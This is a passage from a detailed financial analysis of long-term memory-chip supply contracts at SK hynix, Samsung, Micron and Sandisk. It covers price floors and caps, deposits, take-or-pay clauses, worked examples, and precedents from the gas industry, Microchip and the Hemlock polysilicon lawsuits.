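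There is also reason to doubt that all of Samsung's prices can rise freely, because TrendForce found price caps on nearly half of all purchases. If the caps applied to half of SK hynix's DRAM sales and a fifth of Micron's, they would cover less than a fifth of the market, so they could reach nearly half only if many of Samsung's contracts had them too. This estimate is rough because coverage and market share are measured differently. But Samsung uses several pricing models, so Bank of America may have described only some of its contracts.

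Sandisk combines fixed and variable prices and adjusts the mix to each customer's needs. A fixed price protects Sandisk if market prices fall and the customer if they rise.

Micron's agreements include price caps, which would save customers money if market prices rose above them. This doesn't match 华尔街见闻's description of the price protection in all four suppliers' contracts as one-way, in the seller's favour, although Bank of America's account of Samsung's contracts does. Goldman's milder conclusion that terms have moved towards the suppliers is more plausible. For instance, Micron's take-or-pay customers have to pay for the agreed volume even if they take less.

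### What secures the purchases

Micron's customers have made $22 billion in financial commitments. About $18 billion is cash deposits and $4 billion is letters of credit, under which a bank pays if the customer does not. The deposits are unrestricted, so Micron can spend them, according to S&P Global (2026).

Micron seems to have already received much of the money. Its non-current customer contract liabilities, which are due after more than a year, rose from $568 million to $12.9 billion in the quarter to 3 September, according to *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期* (财联社, 2026). The increase equals about two thirds of the promised deposits. Operating cash flow beat analysts' forecasts by $10.1 billion that quarter, while adjusted operating profit beat them by only $1.9 billion. The deposits probably explain much of the difference.

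Samsung had received about a quarter of its agreed prepayments by the time of its July call, but it has not disclosed the total. Its contract liabilities rose by 8.5 trillion won in the second quarter. If that increase was the first instalment, the total would be about 34 trillion won ($25 billion at the late-October exchange rate), somewhat more than Micron's deposits. This estimate could be well off, because some of the increase may have had other causes and some prepayments may have arrived in July. The liabilities grew little in the third quarter, so most of the prepayments would still be outstanding.

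Sandisk reported more than $11 billion in financial guarantees and $16.5 billion of protection against customer default. It is unclear whether the second figure includes the first. The first equals 12% of the minimum contract value and the second 18%, compared with security worth 22% at Micron.

Visoso also said that 95% of the customers were investment-grade companies, which credit-rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default, and that they generated about $130 billion in operating cash flow. Sandisk has only eight customers with these contracts, and seven out of eight would be 88%. The 95% is probably weighted by contract value, which would mean that any weaker customers account for only about 5% of that value.

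### Why the designs differ

Park attributed the differences to each company's factories and investment plans. Samsung has the most capacity in the industry, so it can sign many customers without depending heavily on any one of them. It also sells to a wide range of Chinese companies. Its yearly extensions suit this approach because they let it decide each year how much of its future output to allocate to each customer.

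Micron is building a lot of new capacity in the United States, and take-or-pay clauses and deposits reduce the risk that customers won't buy what the new plants make. Micron said on its June call that the agreements also reflect the value customers place on its plans for US supply. This may help explain why carmakers such as General Motors signed agreements, though they buy much less memory than cloud providers do.

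Micron doesn't appear to need the deposits to pay for construction, at least while prices are high. Its adjusted free cash flow from March to May alone was $18.3 billion, as much as all the cash deposits together. The deposits are probably more useful as security against a customer backing out, though they would also provide valuable cash if the market fell before the plants were finished.

Sandisk has even less use for customers' cash. It spent only $378 million on capital investment in its latest quarter, 3.4% of revenue, and has promised to return all its surplus cash to shareholders. Guarantees protect its future sales without bringing in money it has no plans to spend. Unlike the three large DRAM makers, Sandisk sells only NAND and has no other memory business to fall back on if NAND prices collapse, which may be why it was willing to fix some of its prices.

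### Why a minimum value is more useful than a share of capacity

An investor who knows only a supplier's contract coverage can't work out how much revenue the contracts guarantee. Suppose two suppliers each make 100 units of memory and commit half of them under contract, the first at a minimum price of $1 a unit and the second at a minimum of $3. Both can report 50% coverage, but the first is guaranteed $50 of revenue and the second $150. Coverage also falls when a supplier opens a new plant, even if its customers still have to buy as much as before.

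A contract's minimum value reflects both volume and price. Micron's $100 billion is the minimum revenue it can legally enforce, according to S&P Global, and it would earn more if prices stayed above the floors. Spread over five years, that is $20 billion a year, or about 9% of Micron's annual revenue at the pace of its latest quarter. Sandisk's $93.9 billion comes to a little over $20 billion a year, about half of its revenue at the current pace. Sandisk has therefore protected a much larger share of its revenue, even though the two totals are similar.

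Coverage is still useful alongside a minimum, because the two together give a rough idea of how high the floors are. Micron's agreements cover about 23% of its output, if we weight the DRAM and NAND shares by its fiscal 2025 sales. At the prices and volumes of March to May 2026, that much memory would bring in about $190 billion over five years. The $100 billion minimum is 53% of this. If output and contracted volumes grew by 20% a year, the same memory would be worth about $283 billion, and the minimum would be only 35%. Micron's statement about margins implied floors above 39%, so they probably average somewhere around 40–50% of spring 2026 prices. (The $100 billion leaves out two of the 16 agreements, so the true figure could be higher.)

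For Sandisk, the same method gives higher floors. If its contracts last four years and cover half of its supply in the first year and two thirds in each later year, the contracted memory would be worth $110 billion at its current revenue of $44 billion a year. The minimum is 85% of that. If supply grows 20% a year, the minimum would be 63%. 华尔街见闻 described Sandisk's floor prices in August as far below the market, but these figures suggest a smaller gap. The fixed part of Sandisk's prices may explain the difference. However, coverage after fiscal 2028 is a guess, and higher coverage in those years would mean lower floors.

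Neither company's minimum total shows how much customers must pay in each year, which matters if prices fall in 2028, as TrendForce expects. If a contract requires larger purchases in later years, less of the minimum would protect the supplier in an early slump. Samsung, the largest memory maker, has no published minimum from which to estimate its floors.

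## How would a price range and a deposit work when market prices move?

A price floor raises SK hynix's income in a slump if customers keep buying, and a cap reduces it in a shortage. SK hynix has not disclosed its floors, caps or deposits, so the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a unit of memory has a market price of 100 and costs 20 to make and sell, which gives the seller an 80% margin, like SK hynix's in the third quarter. Half of the output is under contract, with a floor of 60 and a cap of 110, and customers have paid a deposit of 10 for each contracted unit. The seller gets the market price for the other half. The contract price follows this rule:

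contract price = min(cap, max(floor, market price))

A contract customer therefore pays the market price while it is between 60 and 110, never less than 60 and never more than 110.

| Market price | Contract price | Average price | Unit profit with contracts | Unit profit without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 140 | 110 | 125 | 105 | 120 |

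If the market price falls to 40, the seller's unit profit drops from 80 to 30, a decline of more than 60%. Without the contracts, it would drop to 20.

A market price of 40 would still be above last year's level. SK hynix's average selling price for DRAM is about 3.4 times what it was a year earlier, so if today's price is 100, last year's was about 29. If the market price fell back to 29, unit profit would be 24.5 with the contracts and 9 without them.

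The table assumes that the seller can always sell everything it makes. In a slump it often can't, as SK hynix found in early 2023. Suppose the seller makes 100 units at a total cost of 2,000, the market price is 40, and customers without a purchase commitment buy 20% less than usual. With no contracts, the seller sells 80 units for 3,200 and makes a profit of 1,200. With half its output under contract, it sells 50 contracted units at 60 and 40 other units at 40, for a total of 4,600, and makes a profit of 2,600. The contracts add 1,400 to its profit, compared with 1,000 if the price fell but customers bought as much as usual.

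### The contracts as insurance

The contract price can also be written as the market price with two adjustments:

contract price = market price + max(floor − market price, 0) − max(market price − cap, 0)

The customer pays the seller extra when the market price is below the floor, and the seller gives the customer a discount when it is above the cap. In finance, this combination is called a collar. *Comparing Contract-Based Support Mechanisms for Long-Duration Energy Storage* (2026) applies the terms "floor" and "cap" to revenue instead of price in contracts that support energy storage. A revenue floor would also protect a memory maker against lower volumes, but with a price floor it needs a separate purchase commitment for that protection.

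The seller gets protection against prices below 60 by giving up what it could have earned above 110, rather than by paying a premium as it would for ordinary insurance. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the market price will be 40, a 50% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 140. The floor brings the seller an extra 20 in the first case, or 6 on average. The cap costs it 30 in the last case, which is also 6 on average. The market price and the contract price therefore both average 90, but the contract price varies much less.

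SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. If it is right, it will probably lose more from the price caps than it gains from the price floors. Accepting caps in return for floors still makes sense because the company is about to spend tens of trillions of won on plants and its forecast could be wrong.

Neither side is protected from price changes while the market price stays within the range. A customer's price could rise from 60 to 110, an increase of 83%, without reaching either limit. *Beyond the Fixed Price* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement used in some electricity contracts, called a "reverse collar", in which the buyer pays a fixed price while the market price is inside the range and the floor or cap price when it is outside.

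### When would a customer gain by leaving?

When the market price is 40, a contract customer pays 60. If it leaves and buys at the market price, it saves 20 but forfeits its deposit of 10, so it is 10 better off. The break-even market price is 50. At 55, the customer would save only 5 by leaving and lose the deposit of 10, so it would stay.

Masten and Snyder (1989), in *The Design and Duration of Contracts*, give the general condition. A buyer gains by leaving when

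alternative price < contract price − penalty for leaving

If the customer leaves when the market price is 40, the seller keeps the deposit and sells the unit to someone else at that price. It collects 50 for each unit that had been under contract and 40 for each of the others, an average of 45, so its average profit per unit is 25. That is less than the 30 it would have made if the customer had stayed, but more than the 20 it would have made without contracts.

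The deposit therefore limits how much the floor is worth. At a market price of 20, the floor should bring the seller an extra 40 per contracted unit, but if customers leave, the seller keeps only the deposit of 10. Raising the floor to 80 would not increase that amount.

The break-even price of 50 applies to a customer that still needs the memory or can resell it at the market price. A customer that has cancelled a data centre and can't resell the chips saves the full 60 by leaving, so a deposit of 10 gives it very little reason to stay. Deposits of this size discourage customers from leaving for a slightly lower price, but do much less to keep them in the contract when demand falls.

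In an agreement that lasts several years, a customer that leaves also gives up the cap on later prices. Suppose it has two units left to buy, one this year and one next year, with a deposit of 10 on each. If the market price is 40 in both years, the customer saves 40 by leaving and forfeits 20 in deposits. If the price is 40 this year and 140 next year, it saves 20 this year but pays 30 more next year without the cap, and it still forfeits 20 in deposits. A customer that expects a short slump will probably stay.

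The deposit's effect also depends on when the seller returns it. *Capacity reservation contracts for high-tech industry* (2007) proposes a reservation fee that the seller deducts from the purchase price. Suppose a customer buys one unit a year for five years and pays a total deposit of 50. If the seller deducts 10 from each year's bill, the remaining deposit is always 10 per remaining unit. If the seller deducts it from the earliest bills, the whole deposit is gone within the first year. If the seller keeps the whole deposit until the end, then after three years it still holds 25 for each of the two remaining units, and the break-even market price has dropped to 35.

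### What take-or-pay changes

Under a full take-or-pay clause, the customer owes 60 whether or not it takes the memory. If it buys a replacement for 40, it pays 100 for one unit. Leaving the contract no longer saves it money, however low the market price falls. Micron uses such clauses, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in August that customers had no contractual way out, 박 reported.

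Some take-or-pay clauses charge less than the full price. *The Liquid Buffer* (2025), a study of European energy supply, puts the usual charge in long-term contracts for gas and other fuels at 70–95% of the agreed price. With a floor price of 60, the charge would be 42 to 57, so a customer would gain by leaving only if the market price fell below 18 (at 70%) or 3 (at 95%). Even the 70% charge would discourage leaving far more than the deposit of 10.

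But take-or-pay works only if the customer can pay. If the customer goes bankrupt, the seller has to claim the money alongside other creditors and may recover little of it. With a cash deposit, the seller already holds the money. This is a reason to have both take-or-pay and a deposit, especially with customers that depend on new investment to pay their bills.

The seller may be tempted to break the contract too. At a market price of 140, it receives 110 from a contract customer and could get 30 more elsewhere. If its penalty for not delivering were 10, it would gain by diverting the chips whenever the market price was above 120. *Long term contracting in semiconductor markets*, a June 2026 note from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says long-term contracts often fix damages for a failure to supply and advises both sides to check how any limit on total damages would work.

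### Which terms matter most?

The next table changes one part of the example at a time. At a market price of 100, unit profit is 80 in every case.

| Change to the example | Unit profit at 40 | Unit profit at 140 |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 20 | 120 |
| Original terms | 30 | 105 |
| 70% of output under contract | 34 | 99 |
| Floor of 80 | 40 | 105 |
| No cap | 30 | 120 |
| Customers may cut volume by 20% | 28 | 105 |
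| Customers leave and forfeit the deposit | 25 | 105 |
| Floor reset to 60% of the new market price | 20 | 105 |

Raising coverage from 50% to 70% adds only 4 to unit profit in the slump, while raising the floor from 60 to 80 adds 10. Removing the cap adds 15 in the boom and nothing in the slump. So the reports that SK hynix had dropped its price caps, even if true, would not show how well its contracts protect it in a slump.

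The row on volume assumes that customers may order 20% less than they agreed and buy the rest at the market price. Squire Patton Boggs notes that some contracts require customers to buy the missing units in later years, which makes this option less valuable to them.

Resetting the floor hurts the seller most. If the market falls to 40 and the parties set a new floor at 60% of the market price, the floor drops to 24. It no longer protects the seller, while the cap of 110 still limits the seller's gains. If the cap moved with the market too, the seller would at least get 120 in the boom. The contracts would add 10 to unit profit in every year of the slump with the original floor, but only until the next reset if the floor were reset yearly.

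In a gradual decline, a floor that resets every year may never apply. Suppose the market price falls 30% a year, from 100 to 70, 49 and 34, and each year's floor is 60% of the previous year's price. The floors for the last three years are 60, 42 and 29, each below that year's market price. A fixed floor of 60 would raise the price by 11 in the third year and 26 in the fourth. If the yearly or half-yearly price talks that 박 described also reset the floors, the contracts offer much less protection than one would expect from five-year contracts.

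A limit on how fast the price can fall, like the 5% a quarter that 华尔街见闻 reported for Samsung, slows the decline without setting a minimum price. If the market price suddenly dropped from 100 to 40 and stayed there, the contract price would still be 95 after one quarter. It would stay above 60 for nine quarters and reach 40 after four and a half years. The average over five years would be about 61, almost the same as with a fixed floor of 60.

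The seller would collect much more of that money early, when it might need it most. But the gap between the contract price and the market price would also be widest in the first quarter, at 55, so a customer with a deposit of 10 would have a very strong reason to leave.

### Why would both sides accept an imperfect penalty?

SK hynix might have good reason to accept a deposit too small to hold a customer in a deep slump, rather than insist on a larger one. Masten and Crocker (1985), in *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts*, studied a similar choice in the American natural gas industry, where producers sold gas to pipeline companies under long take-or-pay contracts. They argued that the best penalty is often less than the full contract price, because it is sometimes better for everyone if the buyer doesn't take delivery.

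Suppose a customer has agreed to pay 60 for a unit of memory but then cancels the project that needed it, so the unit is now worth only 5 to the customer. Another company would pay 40, so it makes sense for that company to get the memory. The seller would then lose 20, and a penalty of exactly 20 would cover that loss. More generally, the right penalty is the contract price minus the best price the seller can get elsewhere. With that penalty, a customer leaves only when it gains more from leaving than the seller would otherwise lose.

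By this standard, a deposit of 10 is too small at a market price of 40 and exactly right at 50, so no fixed deposit suits every market price. The right amount also depends on the product. The seller can usually find another buyer for DDR5 at the market price, but a finished HBM stack made for one processor might have no other buyer, and the seller could lose the whole 60.

*Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) summarises evidence from gas contracts signed between 1960 and 1982, which supports the theory. Where fewer pipelines served a gas field, producers had fewer other buyers and take-or-pay obligations were larger. The obligations were also larger where more producers shared a field, because gas that one producer left in the ground could flow to its neighbours' wells. If memory makers follow the same logic, they should demand more security for HBM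 than for DDR5, though nobody outside the companies can check this yet.

The economists R. Glenn Hubbard and Robert Weiner saw take-or-pay payments as a way to transfer money from buyers to sellers. Crocker and Masten reply that gas price controls pushed take-or-pay obligations above their efficient level, by about six percentage points on average in the 1985 study. They add that contracts with such distortions were shorter, whereas producers should have wanted longer contracts if the clauses had only been a way to pay them more.

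The two sides may also prefer to agree on a rough penalty in advance because, as Masten and Snyder point out, a seller's losses can be hard to prove in court. A very large penalty can also keep out competitors. In the example, a rival has to offer less than 50 to win over a customer that is paying the floor price. If the penalty were 40, the rival would have to offer less than 20. Masten and Snyder discuss a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which the buyer and seller deliberately set the penalty too high to get a lower price from a new competitor.

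Price flexibility can partly replace a large penalty. In the gas contracts, Crocker and Masten found that fixed price formulas were less common when the buyer had committed to a large minimum purchase, and concluded that flexible prices and flexible quantities are substitutes. SK hynix's contracts fit this pattern because customers commit to volumes while the price moves with the market. If the contract price were fixed at 100 and the market fell to 40, a customer would save 60 by leaving. If a price range let the contract price fall to 60, the customer would save only 20, so a much smaller deposit could keep it in the contract.

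The comparison with gas has limits because memory makers, at least outside HBM, have always been able to ship their chips to many buyers. A gas well could often reach only one pipeline, whose owner could demand a lower price once the producer had drilled. Take-or-pay clauses protected the producer against this. Craig Pirrong, quoted in Giberson's *Gazprom, Europe, and Long-Term Take-or-Pay Contracts*, argues that the clauses disappeared in the United States after regulators opened the pipelines and producers could sell to many buyers.

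A new memory plant can still depend on a few customers. Crocker and Masten use the term "dedicated assets" for capacity that a seller builds for a large customer and could not fill if that customer stopped buying. A plant built for a handful of cloud providers is close to this, because if they all cut their orders at once, other buyers would buy the chips only at a much lower price.

Stronger commitments would make such plants safer to build, but they would also leave more memory with customers that no longer need it. In the economist Nahim Zahur's model of the liquefied natural gas market, removing the rigid terms from long-term contracts cut investment by 30% but raised overall welfare by 21%, because gas could go more easily to the buyers that needed it most. The percentages may be very different for memory, where plants, products and prices change much faster.

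## Would customers be held to the contracts if demand fell?

Customers would probably be held to the contracts only in part. When past shortages of chips and solar silicon turned into surpluses, suppliers often let customers delay deliveries, pay less or buy their way out, even where the contracts included deposits and take-or-pay clauses. SK hynix's customers have less reason to leave because their prices can fall with the market. Some are also far richer than the companies that broke earlier contracts, but SK hynix would risk the most by suing the richest ones.

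### The sceptics' argument

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal argued that long-term chip contracts are weaker than they look, according to a summary by 华尔街见闻. If SK hynix makes a cloud provider take memory it doesn't need, the provider will store it and, when demand recovers, use up that stock before ordering more. SK hynix will only have brought forward a later sale, and it will have annoyed a customer that can give its next order to a more lenient rival.

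The warehouse problem is worst when contracts are short. Suppose a customer normally needs 100 units a year but needs only 60 this year. If the supplier doesn't enforce the contract, the customer buys 60 this year and 100 next year. If the supplier enforces a one-year contract for 100, the customer buys 100 this year, stores 40 and buys 60 next year, so the two-year total is 160 either way.

Under a five-year contract, the customer has to buy 100 units next year too, so the extra 40 stay in the warehouse until the contract ends. The supplier then loses those sales in the sixth year instead of the second. If the stored memory is out of date by then, the supplier may not lose those sales at all. A take-or-pay clause can avoid the need to store memory, because the customer pays even if the supplier ships nothing. But none of this protects the supplier's relationship with the customer.

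### Microchip's supply programme

The Journal's main example was Microchip, an American maker of microcontrollers, the small chips that control products such as washing machines and car parts. In February 2021, Microchip (2021) told customers in a letter that orders were coming in 70% above the normal rate. It offered priority to customers that placed 12 months of orders they could not cancel or reschedule. The priority applied only to the second six months, and even then Microchip did not guarantee supply. Microchip did not ask for a deposit in the letter.

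Demand weakened two years later. Microchip began letting customers postpone some orders in early 2023. That August it cut the commitment to six months, and on 1 February 2024 it closed the programme to new orders. In its annual report that year, Microchip warned that enforcing the orders might mean going to court, which could damage customer relationships, and that it might not recover its losses.

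Microchip's leniency left some of the surplus in its own warehouses instead of its customers'. At the end of 2023 it held $1.31 billion of inventory, enough for 185 days, up from 167 a quarter earlier. Finance chief Eric Bjornholt said the company had not reduced inventory as much as it wanted because customers had postponed orders for chips that were already far through production, according to AllMind's *Q3 2024 Microchip Technology Inc Earnings Call*.

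Microchip acknowledged that the programme had also left some customers with too many chips, so they ordered less. This is what the sceptics would predict. In August 2025, a year and a half after the programme closed, Bjornholt thought some direct customers were still using up their stock.

They also seem to be right about goodwill. Bjornholt said in *Microchip at KeyBanc Forum* (2025) that every chipmaker had some form of non-cancellable orders during the shortage, but Microchip kept its own for a couple of quarters longer. This contributed to strained relations with about 6% of its customers, though he said the company had since repaired most of the damage. He did not expect Microchip to demand 12 months of non-cancellable orders again. In November 2025 its chief executive, Steve Sanghi, said the company would not make customers buy anything they didn't need.

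However, Microchip's programme was much weaker than a modern memory contract. Customers committed for a year at a time and received only a place in the queue in return. Microchip also had separate long-term supply agreements, which it kept when it closed the programme. 华尔街见闻 therefore went too far in suggesting that suppliers generally released customers from their pandemic-era contracts.

Other suppliers had stronger terms. GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips for other firms, collected payments from some customers that bought less than they had agreed to. Advance payments can keep customers in a contract without making them take the goods on time. Siltronic, a German maker of the blank silicon wafers that chipmakers use, had taken such payments but still let customers with too many wafers postpone deliveries.

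### Hemlock's solar silicon contracts

Supply contracts in the solar industry are a closer match to the new memory contracts. Solar cells are made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that was scarce in the mid-2000s. Hemlock, a producer in Michigan, signed long-term contracts with solar companies and used them to support a huge expansion. When the price of polysilicon collapsed, several customers tried to get out of their contracts.

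One was a German subsidiary of the solar company SolarWorld. Judge Ronald Gilman described its contracts in the appeals court's opinion in *Hemlock Semiconductor v. SolarWorld Indus. Sachsen* (Gilman, 2017). They fixed the price and yearly quantity for deliveries from 2006 to 2019 and included a take-or-pay clause. SolarWorld made large advance payments, which it said were meant to help fund Hemlock's expansion. Hemlock spent more than $4 billion on that expansion. If SolarWorld missed a year's payment, Hemlock could end the contracts and claim everything due for the remaining years.

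For the first few years SolarWorld paid far less than the market price for its silicon. China began subsidising its producers in 2009, and the market price eventually fell below the contract price. Hemlock agreed to a temporary price cut in 2011. When the cut expired, the two companies could not agree on another, and SolarWorld did not buy the agreed quantity in 2012. Hemlock sued in March 2013.

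The courts rejected SolarWorld's 17 defences, including its claims that the contracts had become impracticable and that they broke European competition law. In August 2017 the appeals court upheld an award of nearly $800 million to Hemlock.

By then SolarWorld was insolvent. Bernreuter Research's *Hemlock customer SolarWorld Industries Sachsen also insolvent* predicted that Hemlock would receive little, if any, of the money. SolarWorld's creditors met five days before the appeals ruling, and Hemlock did not get a vote. The German authorities had not yet decided whether its claim was valid, according to Bernreuter Research's *Hemlock Semiconductor outside SolarWorld’s creditors’ meeting*.

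Kyocera, a Japanese solar panel maker, had more success. The same appeals court ruled that the take-or-pay clause in Kyocera's contracts with Hemlock was an unlawful penalty, as Bernreuter Research's *Partial success for Kyocera in polysilicon lawsuit against Hemlock* reported. Michigan law allows a contract to set damages in advance only if they are reasonable compared with the actual or expected harm. The clause let Hemlock collect the full price without making any silicon, and so earn more than if both sides had kept to the contract.

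This could matter to a memory maker with a take-or-pay clause. Suppose a unit costs 20 to make and sells for 60. The supplier earns 40 if it delivers the unit, but 60 if it collects payment without making it. By the court's reasoning, damages of 40 would be easier to defend than 60. If the supplier could use the capacity to make chips for someone else, its loss would be smaller still. Memory contracts may fall under other laws, and the SolarWorld award shows that even this court could uphold a very large claim.

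Kyocera and Hemlock reached a settlement on their polysilicon contract in November 2018. Two months earlier, Kyocera still had to buy about 119.9 billion yen of polysilicon at a fixed price that had been well above the market since about 2011, according to Bernreuter Research's *Kyocera reaches settlement on polysilicon contract with Hemlock*. To end the contract, Kyocera gave up its advance payment, handed over some of the silicon it owned and made a settlement payment. Kyocera (2018) put its total loss at about 51.1 billion yen (roughly $450 million), or 43% of what it would have had to spend.

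Hemlock also sued the Chinese company JA Solar in April 2016 over a take-or-pay contract signed in 2011. The dispute ended with a new contract, which ran until October 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to PV Tech's *JA Solar agrees to accept polysilicon supply contract with Hemlock*.

None of the three customers carried out its original contract in full, but Hemlock kept Kyocera's advance payment and got JA Solar to keep buying. Its biggest problem was SolarWorld, which couldn't pay even though Hemlock's legal claim against it was the strongest of the three.

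### How SK hynix's contracts differ

SK hynix says its deposits and other safeguards will ensure that customers' purchase plans turn into orders and shipments, 권 reported. Microchip's programme had no deposits, but Hemlock's contracts had both advance payments and a take-or-pay clause.

| | Microchip's programme | Hemlock's contracts | SK hynix's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months of orders, later six | Until 2019 for SolarWorld, 2020 for Kyocera | Usually five years |
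| Price | Customer could cancel if it rose | Fixed | Follows the market within a range |
| Security | No deposit in the original offer | Advance payments | Deposits or other safeguards in at least some |
| Take-or-pay | No | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Result | Delays, then closed to new orders | Lawsuits, settlements and a new contract | Not yet tested |

SK hynix's contracts differ from Hemlock's most usefully in how they set the price. Hemlock's customer SolarWorld had a fixed price, so its reason to leave grew every time the market price fell. SK hynix's customers would save money by leaving only if the market price fell far enough below their floor price for the savings to exceed any deposit they would lose. With a high floor, a smaller fall is enough. Sandisk's floors may be well over half of current prices, so its customers could want to leave in a fairly mild slump.

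A flexible price does little for a customer that needs less memory, however. That was the problem at Microchip, whose customers wanted fewer chips.

SK hynix also says its agreements include joint development of next-generation memory (조, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "10여곳과 메모리 장기계약…예치금 등 재무적 장치 포함"*). Solar companies had no such joint work to lose, because polysilicon is a standard material that they could buy from China. A company that designs AI processors has a lot to lose by falling out with an HBM supplier, since it needs that supplier's help years before its next processor goes on sale, while a customer that buys only DDR5 modules has much less to lose.

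Joint development also makes the supplier less willing to enforce a contract. SK hynix needs its memory to be chosen for the customer's next processor, and it can hardly sue the customer while their engineers are working together. Engineers' attachment to Microchip's products helped the company win back unhappy customers, according to Bjornholt, but only after it had relaxed its terms. Close relationships are therefore more likely to lead to a compromise, such as a year's delay in exchange for a longer contract, than to full payment on the original dates.

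SK hynix's risk of losing customers to a more lenient rival depends on what Samsung and Micron do. The three companies earn about 87% of DRAM revenue, so if they all enforced their contracts, a customer would have few other suppliers to turn to. But in a slump each would have idle machines and an incentive to win orders by offering more flexible terms, and competition law forbids them from agreeing not to do so. China's CXMT could also give customers another source of supply, as Chinese polysilicon producers did for Hemlock's customers.

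### Who stands behind the purchases?

The big cloud providers are much safer customers than SolarWorld was. SolarWorld made solar panels, and panel prices fell along with the price of silicon, so its silicon contracts became a burden just as its income was shrinking. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, earn most of their money from software and advertising, so they could probably pay for memory they didn't need even if their AI businesses did badly. It is less clear whether SK hynix would make its largest customers do so.

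The tech giants' finances are less comfortable than they used to be. Until recently they paid for their data centres mostly out of their own cash, but *SK Hynix seeks access to AI investors in $29 billion U.S. listing* (Lipschultz, Wittenstein and Shen, 2026) reported in July that they increasingly raise money by selling debt and shares. This gives lenders and shareholders more say in how much they spend, though it doesn't mean the companies can't pay their bills. If investors demanded cuts, it would be hard to make them without buying less memory, which TrendForce expects to take up 68% of cloud providers' capital spending in 2027.

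AI developers and the younger cloud companies that serve them are more likely to have trouble paying. A developer such as OpenAI agrees to rent computing from a cloud company such as Oracle or CoreWeave. The cloud company orders processors and memory to provide it, and the chipmakers in turn commit money to plants and equipment. Each company has a contract with the next, but all of them depend on the developer earning or raising enough money to pay.

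Oracle had a $638 billion backlog of contracted work at the end of its last quarter before July, according to 华尔街见闻, after signing a huge deal with OpenAI the year before. The combined backlogs of Oracle, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had more than doubled since mid-2025, growing by more than $1 trillion. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said its backlog gave the company an excellent view of future revenue growth.

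Contracted revenue is secure only if the customer can pay. Suppose a developer promises a cloud company $100 billion over five years, and the cloud company promises memory makers $30 billion. If the developer can pay only half, the cloud company receives $50 billion but still owes $30 billion for memory, on top of the cost of processors, buildings and electricity. It may then have to ask the memory makers for a delay. An investor who counted the two contracts as $130 billion of secure revenue would be overlooking that both depend on the developer's ability to pay. The Bank for International Settlements has also warned that such contracts leave companies more exposed if demand disappoints.

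Some of SK hynix's 14 unnamed customers may depend on this chain. A default by a small AI company would do little harm if Microsoft wanted its memory, but much more in a general slump in AI spending, when many customers would want to buy less at once.

### Are suppliers paying for their own sales?

Another worry is that some AI companies lend or invest money that comes back to them as sales, which critics call circular financing. According to 박 and 권 (2026), Nvidia and others had announced plans to put money into building and leasing data centres and then sell their own chips to those data centres.

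Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a new data-centre company, which spends $6 billion of it on the chipmaker's processors. The chipmaker then reports $6 billion of sales that were paid for with its own money. This may be a good investment for everyone if the data centre finds enough paying users, but otherwise the chipmaker loses both its investment and its future sales to that customer. SK hynix would also be hurt, even though it hadn't lent anyone money, because demand for HBM falls when fewer new processors are made.

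It would be unfair to accuse SK hynix of the same thing on the basis of its supply agreements, because customers pay any deposits to SK hynix. The concern is where those customers, or their own customers, got the money.

On its July call, SK hynix said that big technology companies leasing out data centres are starting to earn money from AI infrastructure they have already built, and that these deals do not point to a cut in investment. It added that more efficient AI models would let the same equipment serve more users.

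This is a reasonable answer to the question of whether AI data centres can make money, which is what ultimately matters. But SK hynix did not explain who would bear the losses if they can't. More efficient models could also help AI companies pay for the memory they have ordered while reducing how much they order next. In its July prospectus, SK hynix drew attention to TurboQuant, a compression method that Google unveiled in March 2026, which may let processors handle much more data with the same amount of memory.

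### Why investors still have doubts

Price floors protect a chipmaker's margins only while customers honour them. When Micron said in June that its floors would keep gross margins above their old peaks, Brian Chin of the investment bank Stifel wrote that the historical ceiling was "now a floor", Fortune reported.

Share prices suggest that many investors were less convinced. Micron was worth more than 11 times its expected annual earnings on 22 June, just before it announced its contracts, but only seven times by early July. Part of this drop came from a 14% fall in its shares in one week, and higher earnings forecasts probably explain much of the rest. SK hynix was worth only 6.2 times expected earnings. Investors normally pay much more for profits they expect to last.

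Similar warnings had been around for months. In May, *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted a Harvard chip expert who said that no curve goes up for ever. In July, Ed O'Gorman, head of River Wealth Advisors, told Lipschultz and colleagues that buyers of these shares might be entering a speculative bubble.

The research firm Morningstar (2026) was more measured. In *SK Hynix: ADRs Begin Trading Under New Ticker*, published in mid-July, it judged SK hynix's new US-listed shares fairly valued at about $160, given the long-term risk of another downturn. It gave the company no "moat", meaning it saw no lasting advantage over rivals, and rated the uncertainty of its valuation "very high". Yet it expected EBITDA to rise by half in 2027, from 317 trillion won to 474 trillion, so its doubts were about what would happen after the boom.

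Morningstar published this about two weeks before SK hynix explained the terms of its contracts, so it was not assessing those terms. The explanation did not reassure the market at first. The shares fell 40%, from a close of 2.425 million won on 3 July to 1.446 million late that month. *SK hynix shatters Q2 earnings record amid AI peak concerns* (Nam, 2026) reports that they fell again on the day of the July call, as disappointing results added to fears that the AI investment boom was fading.

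Investors were still nervous in October, when volatile markets and falling chip stocks helped persuade Solidigm to drop its listing.

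## What do the contracts change for other buyers, rival suppliers and investment?

Long-term agreements (LTAs) affect who gets the memory the industry makes next year, but not how much it can make. Buyers without a contract compete for what is left, so their prices can swing more when demand or supply changes. PC and phone makers are already selling fewer devices at higher prices, and some buyers are looking to Chinese suppliers. The contracts give suppliers firmer orders on which to base their investment, but those orders may be too large.

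### Why open-market prices can swing more

Suppose memory makers produce 100 units a year and have committed 50 of them under contract. If other buyers want 10 more units, that is 10% of total output but 20% of the output still for sale. If 70 units were under contract, matching the highest share in Han (2026), *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, the same 10 units would be a third of the output still for sale.

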